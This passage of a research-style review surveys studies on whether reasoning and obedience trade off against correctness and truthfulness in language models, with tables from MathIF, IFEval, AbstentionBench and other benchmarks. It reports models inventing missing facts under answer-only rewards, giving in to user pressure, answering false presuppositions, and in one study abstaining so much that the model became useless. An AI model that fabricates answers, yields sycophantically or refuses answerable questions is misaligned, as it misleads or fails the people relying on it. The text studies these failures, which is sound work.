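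| All 200 | 100 | 80 | 40 | 46 |

Correctness and compliance can appear to go together because models are more likely to achieve both on easy problems and neither on hard ones. MathIF results could be misread in this way, since models followed constraints more often on its school problems than on its harder ones. To remove the effect of difficulty, an evaluator would need to compare responses to problems of similar difficulty with the same kinds of constraint.

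### Three kinds of evidence about trade-offs

Comparing a single model's responses, as MathIF does with its four groups, shows whether passes and failures tend to occur together. Such a pattern can suggest that two demands interfere, but the responses also differ in many other ways, including the difficulty of the problem and the constraints attached to it, and any of these could produce the pattern.

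Comparing models shows whether those that do well on one dimension do badly on another, but because models usually differ in size, training data and training method all at once, it doesn't show what a developer would lose by changing one of these. The wrong-answer study reduces this problem by comparing models from a single family with similar training. Between its smallest and largest models, accuracy on the science questions rose from 65% to 98% while the failure rate fell from 80% to under 1%. Ability and obedience improved together, but within a model of a given size, improving one could still have worsened the other.

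Changing one thing about a model or its prompt can show a trade-off directly, because everything else stays the same. Suppose an evaluator adds a reminder of the constraints to every MathIF prompt and runs the same model on the same problems. If compliance rises from 22% to 35%, correctness falls from 36% to 30%, and the result holds up over repeated runs, then this reminder trades correctness for compliance in this model. A different reminder, or further training, might still improve both.

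## Do reasoning and instruction following trade off?

Reasoning before answering could help a model check that its answer follows the instructions, but long reasoning could also make it overlook some of them. In 2025, several research groups trained or prompted models to reason more and found that the models usually followed instructions less well. But other groups improved one ability with little or no loss in the other, so reasoning itself may not cause the decline.

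### Training models to reason

Fu and colleagues, who created MathIF, also tested how training for reasoning affects compliance with instructions. They started with Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model not trained as a chat assistant. They collected about 18,000 long, correct worked solutions to ordinary mathematics problems from QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model. They trained some copies of Qwen2.5-7B on these solutions, others with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and others with one method followed by the other.

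| Training | Average maths accuracy | Met all constraints on MathIF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.59% | 15.95% |
| Fine-tuning on long workings | 23.10% | 7.86% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 32.82% | 7.62% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 28.39% | 10.48% |
| Reinforcement learning with a format reward | 24.80% | 14.52% |

Fine-tuning on written-out reasoning steps raised maths accuracy by nearly ten points but cut hard accuracy, the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction, by about half, from 67 of the 420 prompts to 33. The model already followed instructions poorly before this training, which did not reward it for following them.

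The last row of the table suggests that much of the loss was avoidable. In that run, the model earned an extra reward of 0.1 for using special markers to separate its working from its answer. Although this reward was unrelated to commas or word limits, the model met all the constraints on 61 prompts, only six fewer than before training. Its maths accuracy was still 11 points higher than before training.

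The results for other models are less consistent. The format reward did not help two versions of Qwen2.5 that specialize in mathematics. Fine-tuning the smaller one on the workings lowered both its maths accuracy, from 18.91% to 14.39%, and its hard accuracy, from 9.28% to 7.86%, so there was no trade-off between them.

In another experiment, Fu and colleagues gave a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, further reinforcement learning with different limits on response length. Responses over the limit earned no reward.

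| Length limit, in tokens | Average maths accuracy | Met all constraints on MathIF |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.13% | 17.14% |
| 1,000 | 28.73% | 19.05% |
| 2,000 | 36.32% | 16.43% |
| 4,000 | 40.03% | 16.91% |
| 8,000 | 39.82% | 14.29% |

They conclude that a higher token limit improves mathematics and consistently lowers compliance. The results at the shortest and longest limits fit this conclusion, but those in between don't. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the model gained almost four points in mathematics and met all the constraints on 71 prompts instead of 72. When the limit was doubled to 8,000, the model met all the constraints on 11 fewer prompts and did no better in mathematics.

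The researchers also lengthened this model's reasoning without further training, by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop. The more often they did this, the fewer constraints the model met on the school math problems from GSM8K. They suggest that long reasoning puts too much text between the constraints and the final answer.

### Repeating the constraints

If distance is the problem, repeating the constraints just before the answer should help. Fu and colleagues tried this by adding "Wait" and the original constraints to the end of each chain of reasoning.

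| Model | Met all constraints | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.81% → 59.29% | 70.00% → 63.81% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.14% → 21.66% | 31.67% → 22.38% |

With the reminder, Qwen3-32B met all the constraints on 65 more prompts but solved 26 fewer problems. Someone who needs correct answers that also meet the constraints might still prefer to use the reminder. If correctness and compliance were independent, the share of responses that achieved both would have risen from about 31% to about 38%.

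The reminder may also have lowered accuracy by interrupting the models' reasoning. A third model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, fell from 51.90% to 30.00% on correctness, even though the share of constraints it met rose by less than one point. Adding "Wait" and an irrelevant sentence to the same reasoning would show how much an interruption alone lowers accuracy.

### Asking models to think step by step

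*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same prompts with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and graded only the final answer. On IFEval, 13 of 14 models met fewer constraints when they reasoned first, while Mixtral 8x7B rose from 53.0% to 56.4%. Reasoning first lowered every model's score on ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions in which some constraints depend on others.

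The size of the loss varied widely. The table below gives IFEval scores for five models, along with two remedies that the researchers tried.

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Step by step, then self-review | Classifier decides whether to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 65.1% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 77.3% | 84.3% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6% | 57.7% | 74.3% | 68.8% |
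| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% | 88.3% | 84.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 92.1% | 90.4% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of these models, lost almost nothing. It also scored 90.2% with its built-in thinking mode.

The researchers read the responses to find out what had changed. Reasoning sometimes helped with structure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked to repeat a request and then name a fashion company in double angle brackets, and it repeated the request only when it reasoned first. In other cases, models planned the content carefully but broke a simple rule such as a word limit, or added a helpful explanation that broke a rule, such as English text in a response that had to be entirely in another language.

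Li and colleagues looked for a cause inside the models. As a language model writes each token, it gives every earlier token an attention weight, which affects how much that token influences the next one. The weights add up to 1. The researchers had GPT-4o find the words in each prompt that stated a constraint, and then calculated

constraint attention = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ) / m

where a₁ to aₘ are the weights on the m constraint tokens, averaged across the network. They averaged this figure over the whole answer and compared it with and without reasoning. Attention to the constraints usually fell when the model reasoned first, and it fell further in cases where reasoning led to a broken constraint than in cases where it helped.

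Some of this fall happens automatically as the text gets longer. If a model spreads its attention evenly over 200 tokens, each gets 0.5%. After 300 more tokens of reasoning, each gets 0.2%, even though the constraints still get as much attention per token as the rest of the text. The difference between helpful and harmful cases is therefore better evidence than the overall fall, though it doesn't prove that low attention caused the failures.

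Li and colleagues also disagree with Fu and colleagues about reasoning length, finding no meaningful link between how long a model reasoned and how well it followed instructions. Fu and colleagues found a link when they sorted MathIF responses by length, but problem difficulty may explain it, since harder problems tend to need longer reasoning and models break more constraints on them anyway.

The results of the remedies also suggest that reasoning can help. In self-review, a model checks its working and answer, and revises them if necessary. This adds more reasoning, yet it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score to more than ten points above its direct score. Self-review worked less well on ComplexBench, where it lowered the scores of 10 of 14 models. The other remedy in the table uses a small classifier, trained separately for each model, to predict which prompts will benefit from reasoning. It recovered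 some of the loss for nearly every model on both benchmarks.

The researchers also tried adding worked examples to the prompt, which often made results worse. Letting each model decide whether to reason raised every model's score on ComplexBench but did not improve Llama 3 8B's score on IFEval.

### Instructions about the working itself

Users sometimes want to control a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. They might ask it to reason in French so they can follow the steps, or set a word limit on the reasoning to save money. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open-weight reasoning models on 300 math and science questions, each paired with one instruction of this kind.

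On average, the models followed 15.6% of instructions about their reasoning and 57.3% of the same instructions when applied to the main response. The best model, Qwen3-235B, followed 25.0% and 78.7%, respectively. No model ever wrote its reasoning entirely in capital letters or in JSON when asked, but DeepSeek-R1 always used the requested language. Kwon and colleagues suggest that training is the cause, because developers reward correct answers on a large scale and pay little attention to the reasoning.

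They then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on its own workings after rewriting them to follow the instructions:

| Fine-tuning examples | Followed instructions about the working | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 77% |
| 238 | 27% | 73% |
| 238, then 715 more | 44% | 68% |

The researchers attribute this apparent trade-off between accuracy and compliance to overfitting, because the training prompts were very different from the test questions. Another of their experiments supports the idea that the two can improve together. When they told models that their working had broken an instruction and asked them to try again, compliance rose by an average of 16.6 points and accuracy also rose, though seeing the first attempt may have helped the models with the second.

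Reinforcement learning is an imprecise way to address this problem. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (November 2026) points out that one local mistake in a long reasoning trace, such as a forbidden comma, lowers the reward for the whole trace. The paper proposes training on small edits instead.

### Training on constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues tested the opposite direction by training a model on constraints and measuring what it lost. They took a version of Tülu 3 from before its final training stage and rewarded it for each constraint it met. In a second run, they added a reward for general quality.

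| Benchmark | Before | Constraint reward | Constraint and quality rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general response quality) | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 | not reported |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 | not reported |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 68.7 | 68.9 | not reported |

The constraint reward barely changed the two reasoning scores. The large drop was on AlpacaEval, in which an LLM judge compares a model's responses to everyday requests with another model's. A model that pads its responses with required keywords will do badly on this test even if it can still do mathematics. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on constraints can make responses less useful, but not that it weakens reasoning.

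The quality reward recovered most of the AlpacaEval score but gave up most of the gain on IFBench. This was partly a result of how the researchers combined the two rewards. Write V for the reward from the constraints and S for the quality score that a separate model gives the response. The total reward is

- V + 1, if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5, if V is above 0 and S is 7 or less
- V, if V is 0 or less

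Raising the quality score above 7 therefore adds 1.5 to the reward. If each constraint is worth one point, a model gains more from a better-written response than from meeting one more constraint. A smaller bonus might have kept more of the gain on IFBench. This run also had 1,100 training steps instead of the usual 2,000 or so.

### Required formats

Another way to test whether following instructions harms reasoning is to require a particular format and see whether the answers get worse. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, compared free-form answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. They gave credit for correct answers even when the format was broken, so the losses they found come from wrong answers rather than formatting errors. The models ran with their thinking modes off.

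The table shows the average change in accuracy across competition mathematics, graduate-level science and ZebraLogic's grid puzzles.

| Model | Change when asked for a format |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −6.6 points |
| Qwen3-32B | −5.8 points |
| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 points |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.9 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 points |

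All six open-weight models tested lost accuracy on average, but the three most recent closed models did not. A model does worse when it has to solve a problem and write valid JSON at the same time, so letting it think first, or having it answer freely and reformat the answer in a second step, recovered most of the loss.

Format requirements may still lower strong models' accuracy on harder problems. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 5.3 points lower on AIME problems when it had to follow a set format, and argues that strong models seem unaffected only because most tests are too easy for them. The control prompt gave the same information in ordinary prose instructions, so the loss didn't come just from a longer prompt. But one year's AIME has only 30 problems, so 5.3 points is fewer than two problems, and a result of this size needs several years' exams or many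 repeated runs to be reliable.

### Rewarding both

If models get worse at following instructions because training rewards only correct answers, rewarding instruction following as well should prevent the decline. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 13,600 instructions with one to five constraints each, mixed with about 6,400 mathematics and science problems. A correct answer to a problem earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, while a response to an instruction earned its average score across the constraints.

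The researchers trained a small model to judge whether responses met style constraints. To get training examples, they generated one response to a prompt that included a constraint and another to the same prompt without it. They treated the first response as meeting the constraint and the second as failing it.

Training raised the IFEval score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 61.7% to 71.7%. Its average on six tests of reasoning and knowledge stayed at 52.0%, but its score on the 2025 AIME fell from 38.7% to 36.0% and its score on a logic test rose. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained ten points on IFEval and 2.5 points on the six-test average.

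Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) got similar results in *VERIF* without mixing in mathematics problems. They trained on VerInstruct, using code to check simple constraints and QwQ-32B to judge the rest.

| Model | IFEval | GSM8K | Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 59.9 → 75.6 | 87.0 → 90.0 | 35.0 → 33.6 | 16.6 → 15.5 |
| Tülu 3, after fine-tuning only | 68.4 → 84.5 | 78.8 → 83.4 | 11.4 → 12.4 | 7.9 → 22.0 |

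Both models gained about 16 points on IFEval, and most of their other scores stayed level or rose. Tülu's AlpacaEval score nearly tripled, whereas the score of Pyatkin and colleagues' model fell by a third. This may be because many VerInstruct constraints concern style and content, so meeting them also improves the response. Tülu also started from a much lower score.

These models are small, and neither group tested them on prompts like MathIF's, which combine a hard problem with constraints. The trained models can follow instructions on one prompt and solve problems on another, but they might struggle to do both at once.

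### Is reasoning itself the cause?

If reasoning itself makes models worse at following instructions, turning it on in an unchanged model should lower compliance. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tested this on IFEval with models whose thinking mode can be turned on or off. Five Qwen3 models did slightly worse with thinking on, by 0.55 to 3.52 points. Of four Hunyuan models from Tencent, three did better, by up to 3.33 points, and one did not change.

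Thinking changed which prompts the models passed more than these small averages suggest. Of the 541 prompts, Qwen3-14B passed 26 only with thinking and 29 only without it. Thinking tended to help with constraints that involve counting or coordinating parts of the response, and to hurt when one stray word or punctuation mark was enough to fail. Senthil Kumar chose these two groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so they would be expected to fit Qwen3. But the pattern also held for all four Hunyuan models, which gained 11 to 20 points on the first group and lost 5 to 10 on the second.

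Much of the loss on exact wording comes from longer answers, which have more places to break a constraint. Across the Qwen3 models, the loss was 8.5 points overall but only about 2 points among pairs of answers of similar length. Reasoning itself may therefore slightly reduce compliance with constraints like "no commas", but it doesn't make models worse at following instructions in general.

Training that rewards only answers doesn't fully explain the loss either. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025), by a team at Tencent, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on seven instruction-following benchmarks after several kinds of training:

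| Training | How the model answered | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Directly | 72.58 |
| None | Step by step | 68.28 |
| Mathematics only | Step by step | 72.12 |
| Constraints only | Step by step | 64.81 |
| Equal amounts of both | Step by step | 73.44 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, with no reward for following constraints, almost eliminated the drop in compliance caused by reasoning step by step. Training on constraints alone made the model worse. The runs also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the type of training. Still, the mathematics result conflicts with the MathIF experiment, in which training on mathematics lowered compliance. This may be because the Tencent team started with a model already trained to follow instructions, while Fu and colleagues started with one that wasn't.

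The Tencent team attributes the result to the quality of the model's reasoning. Before training, the model wrote about 80 tokens of reasoning on ComplexBench, mostly paraphrasing the prompt. After training, it wrote about 300 and scored higher than when it answered directly. During training, the researchers skipped prompts on which the model's reasoned responses were all worse than its direct ones, so that it wouldn't learn from poor reasoning.

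The most likely cause is therefore that models haven't learned to use their reasoning to follow instructions. Training that rewards only answers does little to teach them this, though good general reasoning may carry over to following instructions. Mentioning a constraint in the reasoning isn't enough. Senthil Kumar found that, for counting and structural constraints, how closely the reasoning related to the constraint barely predicted whether the answer met it.

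Tests of stronger models mostly support the view that the trade-off is avoidable. *The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026) tested 13 models or settings on 600 business queries, each with documents and rules about tone, format and scope. GPT-5 broke the fewest rules (660) and tied with GPT-5 mini for the highest accuracy (88%). With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 1,094 rules, down from 1,202, and its accuracy rose from 81% to 82%. The researchers work for Yellow.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, and used the company's own test data. They used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, although it was also one of the models tested.

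*DeepPlanning* (January 2026) reported that thinking also improved Claude Opus 4.5's performance on planning tasks with checkable constraints and reduced its average tool calls per task from 79.5 to 72.9.

Comparisons like these depend on the "off" setting actually stopping the reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (October 2026) found that models told to give only an answer often keep reasoning in the visible text. If some reasoning continues with thinking off, the comparison will understate the effect of thinking, whether it helps or hurts.

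The newest frontier model in these experiments is Claude Opus 4.7, so they don't show how large the trade-off is for the models of late 2026. They also don't fully separate the effect of reasoning from that of training. To do that, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same constrained problems, rewarding one for correct answers alone and the other for correct answers that also meet the constraints, then test both with thinking on and off. If thinking lowered compliance only in the first copy, the cause would be the reward, whereas an equal drop in both would mean the cause is reasoning itself.

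## Does better reasoning or closer obedience make answers less true?

A model may give more false answers than its predecessor because it has less factual knowledge, or because it has the same knowledge but declines fewer of the questions it can't answer. Distinguishing these causes takes more than a count of wrong answers, but separate counts of correct, wrong and declined answers are often enough. Most of the evidence on reasoning points to fewer declined questions rather than less knowledge.

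### More claims from o3

The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), a report on safety testing from April 2025, compares two new reasoning models with an earlier one, o1. One test, PersonQA, asks for publicly available facts about people. OpenAI's accuracy and hallucination rates don't add up to 100%, so both are probably shares of all questions, with the rest being questions the model declined.

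| PersonQA, per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined (by subtraction) | Correct share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 75% |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 64% |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | 43% |

o4-mini got fewer questions right than o1, which OpenAI expected because smaller models know less about the world. o3 got 12 more right and 17 more wrong, because it attempted 29 more. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both accurate and inaccurate, though the company added that it needed more research to understand the cause. On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, the difference was smaller: o3's accuracy was two points higher than o1's and its hallucination rate seven points higher.

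Whether o3 was less reliable than o1 depends on the penalty for an error. If a correct answer on PersonQA earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, o1 scores 31 and o3 scores 26, but o3 scores higher if the penalty is less than about 0.7 points. Both are reasoning models, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effects of reasoning.

### Questions with no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) makes a more controlled comparison by testing reasoning models against the models they were built from. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out essential information. In one example, a user says a vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram for a dog and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight.

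The researchers also made unanswerable versions of mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question. For example, this would turn "One tower dates from 1850 and another from 1867. How many years apart are they?" into "How many years apart are they?" A model passes if it says it can't answer, asks for the missing information or points out the problem.

The two reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which comes from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1, which comes from Qwen2.5-32B. On average, they abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less than the models they came from. They also abstained less in mathematics and science, the fields in which developers had trained them to reason. They often made up the missing information and then solved the resulting problem correctly.

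Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens made its answers to answerable questions more accurate. Its abstention rate stayed level on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. The researchers cut off the reasoning at each limit and forced a final answer, which could discourage abstention. But a shorter limit should interrupt the model more often, so the interruptions probably don't explain why abstention fell at the longer limits. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort.

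### Rewards for right answers only

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the cause is a reward that, like an accuracy score, counts only correct answers and gives nothing for "I don't know". They found some support in Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Abstention fell after the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. That stage rewarded the model for meeting constraints as well as for solving mathematics problems, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

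Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the explanation by training models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. On a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards.

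In one of their examples, the trained model instead made an unsupported assumption. The original problem describes consecutive whole numbers, beginning with 1, on a blackboard. Someone erases one of them, the rest average 35 and 7/17, and the model has to find the erased number. The altered problem leaves out "beginning with 1". The model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Its arithmetic is right, since 37 fits if the numbers run from 27 to 44, but 7 fits equally well if they run from 1 to 69.

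Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training | Answerable problems only | 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained, unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Abstained, unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Correct, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90% | 85% |
| Correct, MATH-500 (harder problems) | 72% | 72% |
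| Correct, 2023 American Mathematics Competitions | 57% | 50% |

This is good evidence that the reward causes much of the decline in abstention, since the training method was otherwise the same. The repair lowered accuracy somewhat, and faulty training data may explain part of the drop. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions, and two of the researchers checked 300 of them and found about 13% invalid. A model that learns to abstain on solvable problems will lose points on other solvable problems.

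The 99% on factual questions is harder to interpret. All the answerable tests were in mathematics, so a model that had learned to decline nearly every factual question would have produced the same figure.

Penalizing wrong answers can also change how often a model answers without making it better at choosing which questions to answer. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on GSM8K with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered. At that accuracy, always answering would earn an average reward of zero, the same as always saying "I don't know", when λ is 0.701 / 0.299, or about 2.34.

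| Penalty λ | 0.59 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 9.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems on which the model abstained after training | 1% and 3% (two runs) | 3% | about 6% | 99% or more (two runs) |

The model kept answering at a penalty of 2.9, slightly above the break-even point, perhaps because training had also made it more accurate, which would raise that point. At a penalty of 9.4, a model that could judge its own chances should answer whenever it is more than about 90% sure, but this one abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. It had learned a single policy for every problem, and abstaining this much made it useless even though it avoided nearly all wrong answers.

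Other reward schemes have produced better results. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), models received a moderate reward for saying "I don't know", and their wrong answers fell significantly without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. According to *KARL* (2026), hallucination rates often stay high when a scheme only penalizes confident errors and doesn't give the model an explicit way to abstain.

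### Doubts that don't reach the answer

If a model could not detect that a question was unanswerable, a better reward could do little to teach it to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their chain of thought and then gave a definite answer anyway. This is only weak evidence that the models detected the problem, because s1.1's training encourages it to write "Wait" and doubt its answer even when it is right. When the judge counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, it also marked models as abstaining on questions they should have answered.

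Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked inside ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model writes its first token, it has a score for every possible token. Write z_c for the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer, and z_a for the highest among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". The difference is

Δ = z_c − z_a

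A model should answer when Δ is above zero and abstain when it is below. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of Δ matched whether the model then answered or abstained.

When the researchers compared a random answerable question with a random unanswerable one, the answerable question had the higher Δ about 81% of the time, so Δ helps predict whether an answer exists. But Δ was also above zero on 27% of the unanswerable questions. The parts of the network that promoted answering acted in earlier layers, and the parts that promoted abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the decision.

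A small classifier that read the activity of these parts chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 points more often than the sign of Δ did. It also reduced unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5, so it didn't improve simply by abstaining more. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that such hallucinations are a failure of control rather than of knowledge. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about reasoning models, which internally distinguished solvable problems from unsolvable ones but did not abstain accordingly.

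These findings concern questions that have no answer. A model that has learned the wrong date for the Eiffel Tower, and gives it with high confidence, may have no such signal to use.

### When reasoning makes answers truer

Reasoning can also help a model detect missing evidence. Tripathi and colleagues also recorded how often Gemini 2.5 Flash hallucinated or abstained with thinking off and on in their study of business queries with supplied documents.

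| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct | Hallucinated | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 81% | 8% | 11% |
| Thinking on | 82% | 3% | 15% |

The paper's text reports that hallucination fell by one percentage point, but the figures in its table add up to 100% only if it fell by five. By the table's figures, thinking mostly replaced unsupported answers with abstentions. OpenAI's o4-mini, which hallucinated often on PersonQA, abstained on 16% of these queries, and the researchers thought it could easily have answered many of them. The same reasoning model can therefore answer too readily from memory and still abstain too often when it has a document to check.

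Turning on thinking in a finished model also differs from training a model to reason. The Gemini result suggests that writing out a chain of thought does not in itself make answers less true, but the experiments by Shi and colleagues show that training for correct answers can.

### General ability and hallucination

Developers train frontier models in many ways at once, so the effects of one reward may not be visible in the finished model. When Jackson and colleagues introduced AA-Omniscience in November 2025, they compared models' scores on it with their scores on the Intelligence Index, which then contained no measure of hallucination. MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but poorly on AA-Omniscience because they often answered wrongly instead of abstaining. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that scored below the frontier on most tests, did well on AA-Omniscience.

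Developers seemed to be making different choices. At the launch, Artificial Analysis said that Anthropic's models led because of their low hallucination rates, while OpenAI's and xAI's models ranked where they did mainly because of their accuracy.

The pattern continued into mid-2026. The blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx, 2026) collected figures from Artificial Analysis in June. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was within four points of GPT-5.5 on the Intelligence Index. Its hallucination rate was 28%, while GPT-5.5's was 86% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's was 94%. By then the index included AA-Omniscience, which should have brought its ranking closer to the ranking by hallucination rate.

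The highest accuracy has risen since, and the number of wrong answers has fallen much further:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (November 2025) | 39% | 81% | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (late 2025) | 54% | 88% | 40 |
| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | 57% | 86% | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 79% | about 57% | 12 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) | at least 45% | 4.2% | at most 2 |

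The figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, and GPT-5.5's accuracy comes from the April leaderboard for Jackson and colleagues' benchmark. The last two rows use the revised, harder question set, so the improvement is probably real.

A strong model can also be cautious. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. A year earlier, Google's leading model gave wrong answers to nearly nine in ten of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

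Claude Fable 5.2 is less cautious and makes few errors mainly because it knows more. The best models now make far fewer false claims, so the pattern that Jackson and colleagues found has weakened in one respect. But general ability still doesn't predict what a model will do when it lacks the answer.

### Prompts that invite a falsehood

A prompt can also push a model towards a false answer that it would not otherwise give. In each of these examples, the response that fits the request most closely is false:

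| Prompt | What invites the falsehood | Truthful response |
|---|---|---|
| Name three moons of Mars. | The required number | Mars has only two, Phobos and Deimos. |
| In what year did Gustave Eiffel design the Brooklyn Bridge? | A false presupposition | He didn't. John Roebling designed it. |
| The same question, followed by "Reply with a year only." | The presupposition and the demand for brevity | The same correction, which breaks the format |
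| I'm sure workers finished the Eiffel Tower in 1887. You agree, don't you? | Pressure to agree | No, they finished it in 1889. |

A verifier that counted the moons would pass a response with an invented third moon and fail the truthful one. Training a model against that verifier alone would reward it for inventing moons. Asking for only a year causes a similar problem, because a model can't correct the question in four digits.

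Unlike the others, the last prompt contains no instruction to agree, so a model that answers the question with "No" has fully followed it. Giving in to the user here is sycophancy.

*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) includes a small test of how pressure to answer affects GPT-4o-mini. The model received ten questions that its documents couldn't answer and ten similar ones with instructions demanding a confident answer. The published totals imply that it answered one of the first ten and five of the second. It answered more often under pressure, as expected, but the two groups contained different questions and only ten each.

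### Asking about things that don't exist

Jung and Gonen (2026) ran a much larger test of the effect of a false presupposition, called *PHANTOMBENCH*. They generated 62,411 names for things that don't exist by recombining parts of real names. The results included "entermolecule chemistry" (from "nuclear chemistry"), "Battle for Wagner" and "Delta Air train crash". They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, then asked models questions about the rest. They counted any response that didn't abstain or dispute the name as a hallucination.

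Six small open-weight models hallucinated on 33.4% of questions about what a name meant, but on only 16.2% of questions about whether the thing existed. The gap was often wider in other models. These are their rates for the invented terms:

| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% |
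| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash correctly rejected nearly all the made-up terms when asked about them directly, yet explained two-fifths of them when the question assumed they existed. It must have been able to recognize the problem in most of those cases, so lack of knowledge can't be the main explanation. It did no better on these terms than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it invented dates for made-up events and works much less often (14.3% of the time, down from 37.8%).

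Part of the gap may come from the form of the questions. "Does it exist?" can be answered with just "no", so a model that habitually says no would look well informed. The models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Responses that abstain can still contain false claims about related matters, which Jung and Gonen found in 11 of the 64 they read.

The reasoning models tested had higher hallucination rates than most of the others, which is consistent with AbstentionBench. But GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium reasoning than at low. The rates exclude some of its longer attempts, which ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, and this may have made the medium level look better than it was. Still, the result gives no sign that more reasoning makes a given model more likely to accept false claims.

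Jung and Gonen also noticed that web search often helps commercial chatbots reject an invented name, because the search finds nothing. Search would help less with rare but real terms, which models handled much like invented ones.

### Does training for obedience do harm?

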